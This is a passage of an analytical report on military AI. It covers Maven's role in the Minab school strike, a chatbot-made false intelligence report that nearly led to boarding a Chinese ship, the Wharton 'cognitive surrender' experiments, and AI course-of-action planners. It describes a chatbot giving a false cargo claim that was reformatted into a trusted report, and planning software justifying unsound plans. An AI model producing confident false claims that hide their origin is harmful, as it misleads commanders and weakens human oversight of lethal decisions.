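Maven also contains a language model, Anthropic's Claude, and reports differ on how much it did in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says it scans and summarises documents. Military Times adds that it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently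 had no decisive role in choosing targets. In any of these roles, a model that works from a database will repeat the database's mistakes unless someone has it check the records against other sources.

On paper, people approve each target several times. The New Indian Express lists the approvers as intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeteers (who develop targets and match them with weapons), legal advisers and commanders. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which is responsible for the Iran campaign, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

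### How the school stayed on the list

The school stood less than 100 yards from an IRGC naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International analysed satellite images and dated the wall separating them to between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website.

The US military's authoritative record of such sites is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst reviewing possible targets noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to MIDB. The remark never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several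 more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule.

The New York Times found that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery, which, according to later accounts, did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because a picture from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. Either the imagery was older than reported, or it showed the school and somebody who looked at it did not recognise the building as one.

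The collapse of diplomatic talks shortly before the war then left the military only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. Analysts could not refresh every record in time. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, cites CNN's finding that analysts began with mobile and higher-threat targets and left fixed sites like the school largely unverified. Starting with mobile targets was reasonable for finding missile launchers, but the record for a fixed site can also become outdated if the building's use changes.

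Maven listed the school as an IRGC facility and recommended it as a target for the first day. *Minab School Strike*, The Free Press Journal's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Pentagon investigators found that the people who handled the target remained highly confident that it was an IRGC site. Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. US doctrine also gives commanders the option of target vetting, in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command vetted targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure.

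Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have provided another check. Such teams help confirm that targets are military and list places not to strike, including schools (Michigan Public, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90%, and Central Command's reportedly went from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites a ProPublica report that the command later refilled a few of the posts for the Iran campaign. No specialist reviewed the Minab site, and the rules did not require such a review.

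If the full team of ten had shared 1,000 targets over three eight-hour days, they could have spent about 14 minutes on each, while one person would have had less than a minute and a half. Fourteen minutes is short, but it is enough for an internet search, and the school appeared even in Iranian business listings.

Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. The Bulgarian article *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца* attributes the same figures to the local prosecutor. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, records at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded at the school and a neighbouring pharmacy. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a statement by Iranian authorities that at least 175 died. Some reports give 168 as the total number of dead instead of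 the number of children.

### Several reviews of the same record

How much safer five reviews of a target are than one depends on whether the reviewers use different evidence. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are wrong and each of five reviewers independently catches half of the errors that reach him. On average, only 10 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.3, errors would get through.

If a share *s* of the errors cannot be detected from the material that all five reviewers use, the number that get through is 10 × [*s* + (1 − *s*)/32]. When *s* is one half, about 5.2 wrong targets remain, and five more reviewers of the same material would lower that only to 5.0. One person who looked outside the file could catch more errors than all five extra reviewers.

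Minab seems closer to the second case. The lawyer and the commander could conclude that an IRGC naval facility was a lawful and useful target without checking whether the site was still one. According to the targeting doctrine that the Los Angeles Times describes, MIDB is also the national database for no-strike lists, so the outdated entry that put the school among the targets could also have kept it off the no-strike list.

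### Each side thought the other was checking

In September 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former US officials. According to NDTV's summary, *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, officials said that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the underlying data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault.

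If both accounts are accurate, the staff made an omission error. An imagery specialist who believed that Maven compares each record with recent evidence would take the absence of a warning beside a target to mean that the comparison had found nothing, when no comparison had taken place. The specialist could make this error without thinking that Maven was good at recognising schools, simply by assuming that a person or a system had already checked the target.

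Suppose that 1% of records are wrong. If Maven caught 90% of the wrong records and never flagged a correct one, about 0.1% of the unflagged records would be wrong. If Maven did not check the records, the figure would stay at 1%. A specialist who mistakenly believed that Maven had checked them would therefore underestimate the chance of a wrong record by a factor of ten. He could not discover his mistake from the screen, because a checked list looks the same as an unchecked one.

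Palantir's position is also reasonable taken alone. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of Maven's data. They added that users often understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. A company that expects its customer to supply verified records has no reason to build a second check, and the customer has less reason to verify the records if it expects the software to do so. Until a wrong target got through, ordinary use would not show either of them that the records were going unchecked.

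It is less certain that this was automation bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' strict sense. The school's website and the satellite images were public, so contrary evidence existed, but a reviewer who had only minutes for each target may not have had a fair chance to find it. Trusting a function too much also differs from believing in one that does not exist. A sentence in the training material could correct the false belief, but decades of research on complacency suggest that it would do less to reduce excessive trust.

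The claim is limited as evidence because the officials were anonymous and spoke of "some" personnel, and it is not public whether these included anyone who handled the Minab record. Acting on Maven's recommendation would also be a commission error, so the same person could have made both kinds of error.

### The warnings that commanders reportedly set aside

CNN's reporting in July complicates this explanation. Three people familiar with the matter said that the databases did contain warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was years out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency". According to the Bulgarian article, CNN's sources also said that a senior officer had to approve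 such a site before it could go on the strike list.

A commander who reads a warning and approves the target anyway has accepted a risk rather than made an omission error, and teaching him to trust Maven less would not change that. But the two reports may describe different people. Straight Arrow News places the warnings in MIDB and MARS, while the staff in Bloomberg's account expected an alert from Maven. If a commander dismissed the warning early on and it was not transferred to Maven with the target's record, everyone who handled the target later would have seen a senior officer's approval and no warning. Whether the warning was transferred is one of the most important facts not publicly known.

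The warning may also have been easy to dismiss because it indicated that a record was old, not that the building was a school, and much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 targets had such a warning, and that ten of the 1,000 were wrong, all of them among the 600. Each flagged target would still have about a 98% chance of being correct. A commander in a hurry could therefore feel safe approving any one of them, but approving all 600 would lead to strikes on ten wrong places.

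The Pentagon's investigators could probably settle much of this, since they examined targeting records, communications and computer logs. Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead the inquiry. The general submitted the findings in April, but the command kept them. CNN's sources also said that leaders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, although a US official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace it. In July, AP (2026) noted that there was still no final public account, though the military had evidence almost immediately. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest.

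The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, and President Donald Trump has said that nobody may ever be able to say what happened. A UN investigation found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

### The case that people were to blame

Less than three weeks after the strike, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that humans, not AI, were to blame. The site probably came from a target list people had compiled over decades, long before Maven. They said the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones it has already listed. Albergotti concludes that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

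Later reporting has supported most of this. People created the record and failed to correct it, and no published evidence shows that Maven changed the label or chose the school independently. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026, in *Newsweek*) also reports former officials' view that the systems largely worked as programmed and that the humans behind them may have been unable to keep up. Albergotti's sources explain how the wrong label got into the database, which is a separate matter from the failure to catch it. On that failure, Bloomberg's sources explain why staff might have stopped looking for wrong labels.

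The claim that more AI would have prevented the strike is plausible, but it leaves out that the military already had computer vision that could compare old and new satellite images. By Albergotti's account, reviewers would normally request that comparison only after noticing something odd, so use of the tool still depended on human attention. Comparing images of every target automatically would remove that dependence.

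Detecting the change was also not enough. An analyst had already detected it in 2019, but the finding stayed in a tool that did not feed the targeting database. An algorithm that detected the football pitch would have helped no more if it had stored its finding in the same place. No rule or connection between systems made someone settle the question before the building could remain on the target list.

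Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, does not fully agree with either side. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could hardly find people to fill the posts. In Albergotti's article, he also warned that people may come to rely too much on machine outputs and cut short their own review.

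The speed of the strikes connects the human and technical explanations. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. If one record in 1,000 were wrong, they would have struck one wrong target on the first day and 13 by the end of the month, even if the software made no mistakes. Maven did not create the old records, but it cut the work on each target to minutes, which helped the military use far more of them before anyone had updated them.

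### Adding the missing check

After the strike, Palantir reportedly gave Maven new functions that recheck the underlying intelligence, look for reasons to disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. In June the Pentagon announced an effort to use AI agents for similar checks, such as comparing targets with public sources like Google Maps and passing anomalies to a person. With these changes, Maven would do roughly what staff had reportedly believed it already did.

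Whether they make strikes safer depends on how the staff respond. If Maven catches a share *m* of wrong records and staff catch a share *h* of those that remain, then a share (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*) of all the wrong records gets through. The invented figures below apply this formula to ten wrong records.

| Situation | Maven catches | Staff catch | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff know that Maven does not check | 0% | 60% | 4 |
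| Staff wrongly believe that Maven checks | 0% | 20% | 8 |
| Maven checks and staff stay careful | 50% | 60% | 2 |
| Maven checks and staff relax | 50% | 20% | 4 |
| Maven checks well and staff relax | 80% | 20% | 1.6 |

The second row is the situation Bloomberg's sources describe. The change to Maven improves on it in every case, even if the staff are as trusting as before. But the fourth row is no better than the first, in which Maven had no such function and everybody knew it.

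The change will probably deepen reliance on Maven while reducing errors, at least at first. Some staff already expected a warning without good reason. They will now have grounds to expect one, and each useful warning will strengthen the habit. This reliance is acceptable if the check works well and staff know what it misses. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon is known to have published the share of errors the check catches, and without that figure staff cannot judge how much to trust it.

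The source of the new evidence matters as much as the rate. If Maven reviews a record using the same old imagery and the same database, it will miss the same errors as the human reviewers. Checking the site against current images or public maps would avoid this, although a map can also be out of date, and an enemy who knows about the check could label a barracks as a school. If CNN's account is right, even a better warning won't save anyone when a commander can set it aside to meet a deadline. A rule that keeps a flagged site off the target list until a named person has looked at a recent image would address that, but it would mean fewer targets on the first day.

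Investigators could plant outdated records to test Maven and the staff who use it, much as they could plant names to test Lavender's reviewers. The test would show how many of the records Maven flags and how the share that staff find changes over several months. It is increasingly needed because the Pentagon decided in March to extend Maven to every branch of the armed forces, and Maven is now used for planning as well as targeting.

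### Maven's early use in Somalia

The Minab strike is a single case, so it cannot show whether Maven makes strikes more or less dangerous for civilians overall. Shabibi's study for Airwars, published in November 2026, examines that question in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Engineers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. By then the United States had carried out raids and drone strikes there for more than a decade, mostly against the armed group al-Shabaab.

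The study finds that civilian harm increased when AI was introduced and that there is no evidence that AI reduced it. The second finding usefully challenges the claim that such systems protect civilians, because anyone who makes that claim should be able to point to places where harm fell. The timing of the increase is not enough to establish its cause.

The number of strikes is the most obvious alternative explanation. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي*, citing The Guardian, gives 219 US strikes in Somalia during Trump's first term and 51 during Joe Biden's presidency. Suppose 20 strikes a year harm ten civilians. If the military tripled the number of strikes to 60 without changing how it chooses targets, harm would rise to 30 civilians a year, though each strike would be no more dangerous than before. Comparing harm per strike would remove this effect, but not the effects of changes in where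 the strikes took place or whom they targeted.

The rules for authorising strikes could also affect civilian casualties. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an analysis of 884 air operations, based on Airwars data, which linked civilian casualties to these rules and to the harm that commanders may accept. If a government loosens the rules at about the time it introduces new software, a comparison of the years before and after will include the effect of the looser rules in the estimated effect of the software.

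Controlling for the number of strikes could hide part of AI's effect. If Maven found more targets and so made more strikes possible, the additional deaths would be partly a result of Maven even if harm per strike stayed the same. To measure this effect, researchers would have to know how many strikes the military would have carried out without Maven.

The data on civilian harm are also disputed. According to The Guardian, US Africa Command acknowledges six civilian deaths from its operations in Somalia, while Airwars has recorded 103 incidents that may have killed up to 170 civilians. Ideally, researchers would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes in the same months that did not. The military has the records to do this, but the number of strikes Maven's algorithms assisted remains classified.

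## The chatbot report that nearly led to boarding a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. An analyst had taken that claim from a chatbot, and it was false. Officials discovered the mistake when military aircraft were already in the air. Unlike the staff who planned strikes with Maven, who knew they were using software, the officers who acted on this report apparently did not know that its main claim came from a chatbot.

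### From a manifest to a boarding party

Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident on 18 September in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at Special Operations Command began with intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the ship's cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

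The report circulated across the US military, and armed personnel got ready to board. Ynetnews writes that officials examined the report more closely only shortly before the planned operation, and then found out about the chatbot. They called the operation off. CNN quoted a source who called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Nobody can test the claim about war, because it depends on how China would have responded.

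### What is still unknown

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not report the ship's destination either. Without knowing the cargo, outsiders cannot tell what kind of mistake the chatbot made. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* says the chatbot invented cargo details, while most accounts say it misidentified a real material. If it invented an item, anyone who opened the manifest could have seen that the item was not listed. But if the manifest listed carbon fibre, for example, which is used in both uranium centrifuges and bicycle frames, noticing the mistake might have taken a specialist in nuclear equipment.

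It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. It drew on classified intelligence, so it was probably connected to a government network, but that doesn't show who built it. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

The most important missing detail is what prompted the military to re-examine the evidence. If it routinely does so before boarding a foreign ship, an ordinary safeguard worked, though very late, but if one officer happened to be curious, the military was lucky. The ship's nationality may also have mattered, since an operation against China would attract more scrutiny than a strike on one of the 1,000 targets hit on the first day of the war. A similar false claim about a less sensitive target might have gone unnoticed.

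Inspectors general may eventually provide official answers. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for investigations of this incident and the Minab strike. Their letter relies on the public reporting, so it does not independently confirm what happened. It also attributes the chatbot report to the Pacific command, whereas Ynetnews places the analyst at Special Operations Command and says only that the information came from the Pacific.

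### How the second use of AI hid the first

The chatbot's first answer contained the error, and the second use of AI put that error into a report format that commanders are used to trusting. If the analyst had pasted the chatbot's answer into an email, a reader might have asked where it came from. The formatting probably removed the clearest sign that software had made the judgment, even though formatting looks like a more harmless use of AI because nobody is asking the software to judge anything.

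American intelligence agencies have rules that should make a report's origins visible. *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, instructs analysts to identify the sources and methods behind their judgments. A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires agencies, with some exceptions, to include sourcing information in every version of a covered report they send out. It is not publicly known whether the ship report fell under these rules or complied with them.

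Even a fully sourced report could have hidden the problem. If its footnotes had cited the manifest and three intercepted messages, all genuine, they would not have shown that a chatbot had wrongly inferred from those documents that the ship was carrying nuclear components. Pangea Research notes that neither directive tells analysts how to document their use of an AI tool. A separate standard does, but it covers open-source work, and this chatbot also used classified material.

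SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* argues that a report's professional form used to be better evidence of the work behind it. The person who wrote a judgment had usually also assessed the sources, and a reviewer could ask that person to justify it. The article says AI generation removes this person. That overstates what happened with the ship report, because a reviewer could still question the analyst. But an analyst who had not checked the chatbot's reasoning could do little more than repeat its conclusion.

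### Labelled and unlabelled advice

An officer who reviews a name from Lavender or a target in Maven knows that software is involved. He may trust it too much, but he can consider its error rate or ask what it fails to detect. An officer who read the ship report thought he was relying on a colleague, so he had no reason to do either, and training him to be sceptical of AI would not have helped. Senior Israeli commanders were reportedly in a similar position when the intelligence reports they received did not distinguish algorithmic recommendations from human ones.

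The term automation bias therefore fits the analyst better than the readers, though even for the analyst it depends on whether evidence against the chatbot's answer was available. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the incident appears to be a textbook example of the bias, but he acknowledges that CNN's report does not establish exactly how the analyst used AI. His conclusion is therefore premature.

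Labelling AI-assisted reports is the obvious remedy, but it helps less as AI use spreads. Suppose officers receive 1,000 reports and have time to check 100, and that checking a report always reveals any error in it. Suppose also that 5% of reports are wrong when analysts work without a chatbot and 20% when they rely on one. The table compares checking reports at random with checking only labelled ones.

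| Reports that rely on a chatbot | Wrong reports in total | Errors found by checking 100 at random | Errors found by checking 100 labelled reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 | 6.5 | 20 |
| 500 | 125 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 900 | 185 | 18.5 | 20 |

The label triples the number of errors that officers find when one report in ten relies on a chatbot, but it hardly helps when nine in ten do. The US military may be moving towards the second case, since the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to give three million personnel access to AI models. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million had used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform within five months. A more useful label would mark which claims came from a chatbot and state whether a person had checked them against the original source.

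Readers may also ignore a label. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* trusted software less than human officers, so hiding the software's role might have increased their trust, but the West Point cadets treated advice from the two almost the same. A label might have made the officers in the ship case more cautious, but the evidence is inconclusive.

### The Wharton experiments

The failure began when the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied that step in three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, with 1,372 participants in the pooled analysis. Each participant tried to solve seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous example of such a puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents,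 but it costs five.

Participants with access to AI could choose to consult ChatGPT beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, held in a laboratory, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. The second compared 228 people who had 30 seconds per puzzle with 257 who had no limit. In the third, 238 people received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right, while 212 received neither payment nor feedback.

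| Condition | Correct answers without AI | Wrong chatbot answers followed by those who consulted it |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 80.0% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 57.7% |

Many of the 80% who followed the chatbot's wrong answers would probably have made the same mistakes without it, because people tend to give those answers anyway. In the first experiment, people without AI were wrong 54% of the time. If those who consulted the chatbot would have done equally well alone, its wrong answers added about 26 mistakes per 100 consultations, and about a third of the people who followed a wrong answer would otherwise have been right.

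The effect is still large, even though participants opened the chat in only about half of the trials. Over all trials, their accuracy rose to 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and fell to 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who had more faulty trials were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which measured confidence for each puzzle, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

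Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they inferred the lack of scrutiny from the answers, so someone who carefully read the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would count as having surrendered, as would someone who copied the number without reading anything.

### Time limits, payment and feedback

The 30-second limit made people less accurate but did not make them follow the chatbot's wrong answers more often. Gupta (2026) writes in the opinion article *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* that people under the limit had about three times the odds of following a wrong chatbot answer instead of overriding it. That figure, from the pooled analysis, compares following a wrong answer with overriding it *and* solving the puzzle. Under time pressure, the share of people who did both fell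 by about 12 percentage points to 6.2%, while the share who rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points. Much of the change therefore came from people who rejected the chatbot's answer but could not find the right one in time. The pathologists in Rosbach's study similarly made worse errors under time pressure but did not show automation bias more often.

An officer with a ship to board may only need to reject a doubtful claim about the cargo, because he can delay the operation without knowing what the cargo is. The pooled figure therefore overstates the danger of haste when a person can safely reject a claim without knowing the right answer.

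Payment and feedback helped more. They raised the rate at which people overrode wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3% and slightly increased how often people followed right ones. However, people who received both were correct in only 45.5% of trials with a faulty chatbot, compared with 64.2% when they had no AI. This 19-point gap was wider than the comparison group's 12-point gap because payment and feedback improved unaided reasoning even more than resistance to the chatbot. The experiment combined the two measures, so it cannot show whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement.

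### How far the results apply to trained analysts

The experiments showed that people followed an AI's wrong answers, not that they knew the answers were wrong. Their high confidence suggests that most did not know. News coverage has made the results sound more damning. Defense One (2026), for example, wrote that users rely on an AI's judgment even when they know it is wrong.

Trained analysts have some advantages over these participants. They usually have more than 30 seconds, know their subject and can ask a colleague. They may also reason better than average, which matters because participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers in the first experiment. People who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers. CNN's sources worried about such trust among younger analysts, who are used to these tools and may not examine their output closely enough.

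An analyst's job is harder in other ways. A participant could check the chatbot's answer using only the puzzle, but an analyst checking a claim about a ship's cargo has to read the manifest and the intercepts, and perhaps learn what a component does. Analysts also rarely get the immediate feedback that helped in the third experiment, because they may never find out whether a claim was true. And a real chatbot is usually right far more often than this one was, so complacency is more likely to develop.

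The percentages should not be applied to intelligence work, but the general pattern probably carries over, since experienced radiologists and pathologists also gave up correct judgments for wrong advice. The experiments offer no evidence about the officers who received the ship report, because no participant read a document that someone else had written with a chatbot.

### Poor analysts existed before AI

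Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that "before AI, we always had bad intel officers". Such officers did not question where their data came from or tell colleagues how uncertain it was. FAS's *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities* dates the sourcing directive, which reflects the same problem, to October 2007, long before analysts had chatbots. An analyst could have misread the manifest without any software and written an equally false report.

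Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. The Wharton results support the claim about confidence, at least for puzzles.

AI also makes careless work harder to recognise. Suppose 20% of all reports are careless, and that before AI, 80% of careful reports and 30% of careless ones looked professional. Careless reports would then have made up about 9% of those that looked professional. If AI makes every report look professional, that share rises to 20%, even though no analyst has become less careful. Readers who still judge reports by their appearance will trust them too much.

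By helping analysts write more reports, AI could increase the number of false ones even if it lowers the error rate. An analyst who writes ten reports a week with an error rate of 4% produces an average of 0.4 wrong reports a week. With AI, the same analyst might write 30 with an error rate of 2%, or 0.6 wrong reports a week, and reviewers would have a third of the time for each report. One of CNN's sources said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI is increasing the pressure on analysts to publish quickly.

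Two analysts who ask the same chatbot may also get the same wrong answer, and a commander could take their two reports as independent confirmation. Analysts who work alone will often misread a document in different ways, and their disagreement may alert a reader to the mistake.

A chatbot might also have caught the false cargo claim by comparing each claim in the draft with the cited documents, provided it did not repeat the original mistake. Accurate chatbot answers improved performance in all three Wharton experiments, so banning chatbots would have drawbacks too.

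No one knows whether AI has made false intelligence reports more common. One source told CNN that the ship incident was not an isolated case, but nobody has published an error rate for reports written with or without AI. The inspectors general could estimate both rates by sampling reports from before and after analysts began using chatbots and tracing each main claim to its source.

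## Experiments in which AI writes battle plans

Armed forces are testing software that drafts battle plans. In US Air Force experiments in 2025, AI tools produced plans in seconds, and the best tool's plans were sound about twice as often as those people wrote. However, the published results don't show how often staff notice the unsound plans, and checking every plan the software produces could take far longer than writing one by hand.

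### How a staff makes a plan

A staff usually prepares several alternative plans, called courses of action (COAs), for the same problem. If a brigade has to take a town across a river, one COA might send most of its tanks over the northern bridge while a smaller force keeps the defenders busy in the south. Another might send the whole brigade across at night further upstream. Each COA gives the units their tasks and states the purpose of the operation and where the commander will accept risk.

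The US Army handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process*, from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, divides the development of courses of action (COAs) into eight steps. Planners compare the strength of the two sides, including factors that are hard to count, such as morale. They brainstorm options and work out how many units each task needs, partly from historical force ratios. They then write a broad concept, decide which headquarters will control which units, and produce a short statement and a map sketch for each COA. Finally, they brief the commander, who selects or changes the COAs that the staff will analyse further, or rejects them all.

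Every COA must be feasible with the time, space and resources available, acceptable in its expected losses and risk, suitable for the commander's aim, clearly different from the other options, and complete. The handbook also warns staffs against developing one good COA among several throwaway ones, which would leave the commander with no real choice.

Making a plan by hand is also a way of checking it. A planner who assigns units to a river crossing finds out if there are too few. An officer who receives a finished plan must either repeat that work or accept the plan unchecked.

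### COA-GPT

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe a planning assistant they built at the Army Research Laboratory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a language model now several generations old. The user enters the objective, the terrain and the units on both sides with their positions. The model also gets standing instructions, which include extracts from military doctrine and require it to order every friendly unit either to move to a point and fight whatever it meets or to attack a particular enemy unit. Within seconds the model returns options, each with a name, a summary and a map. The user picks one and asks for changes in ordinary language. Once the user approves the plan, the software runs it repeatedly in a simulation and scores it.

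The standing instructions also tell the model to explain why each plan is feasible, acceptable and suitable, so it will justify bad plans as well as good ones in the language of Army doctrine. The false ship report similarly used the format of a proper intelligence report. In the instructions' sample plan, which the model is supposed to imitate, the order for an aviation unit mistakenly carries the identification number of an infantry unit. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but a commander skimming the orders for 16 units could easily miss a similar error.

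Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. The 16 friendly units had to cross a river and seize an objective defended by 17 enemy units. A plan gained ten points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost ten points for each friendly unit destroyed or driven back over a bridge. The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4% less on average than a human expert.

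COA-GPT's result was close to the expert's, even though the expert steered his units throughout the battle while COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start. But the enemy was easy to plan against, because its ground units held fixed positions and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the expert or the other AI methods, possibly because it could not adjust its orders during the fight.

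The scoring partly hid those losses. A unit that crosses a bridge, destroys one enemy unit and is then destroyed still earns 10 + 10 − 10 = 10 points, and civilians do not affect the score. *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of tests for military language models, warns that rewarding enemy casualties and captured ground risks repeating the mistakes of attrition warfare, and argues that tests should also check whether models respect legal and ethical limits.

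Human feedback improved the plans, but the researchers gave every plan the same two corrections, one of which was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft. The experiment therefore shows that the software can follow a good correction, but not that a commander would know which correction a plan needs.

The Army was still developing COA-GPT in July 2026, when it took a newer version to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), leaders can now show the software what they want by drawing on a shared map, and it is meant to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds. The laboratory still has to work out how such software changes a planning staff's responsibilities.

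### Software for the whole planning process

In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose software for every stage of planning, but they have not tested it. A language model would extract the mission and the higher commander's intent from written orders, and other models would combine images, speech and sensor data into a map of the enemy. The system would generate options, play each one in a wargame against the enemy's most likely plan, and compare them by probability of success, expected losses and reliability. The commander would see the reasons for each result before choosing.

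The design shares a weakness with the repeated reviews of the Minab school, in which everyone relied on the same record. Park and his co-authors suggest that one AI model could produce both the enemy's plans and the friendly ones. If that model wrongly predicts that the enemy will defend the bridges, it will write a plan to beat that defence, and the wargame will then show the plan working. The Army handbook tells staffs to prepare at least the enemy's most likely and most dangerous plans, which offers some protection against a single wrong guess.

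The enemy map may contain guesses too. The software would use solid lines for units that sensors have found and dashed lines for units whose positions it has estimated. This is a sensible way to show uncertainty, but a commander who looks only at the final result will not see it. An 80% chance of success is much less reliable if the software guessed the positions of most enemy units in the wargame.

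### DASH-2

In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments in Las Vegas under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). For the second, in July, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools for the narrow task of choosing the best available weapon for a target. According to the official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the tools answered in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem.

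Other officials gave different figures. Major General Robert Claude said that people wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the AI tools were 400 times faster per plan. In *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, Collins (2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, put the gain at 16 times. The two men may have been describing different tools or different parts of the work, but the software was much faster by any of these figures.

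The general added that the machine-written plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Their errors were subtle, such as failing to account for the right kind of sensor for the weather. He expected to need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future. Henley says the software is as accurate as people. Both can be true, since people also make unworkable plans.

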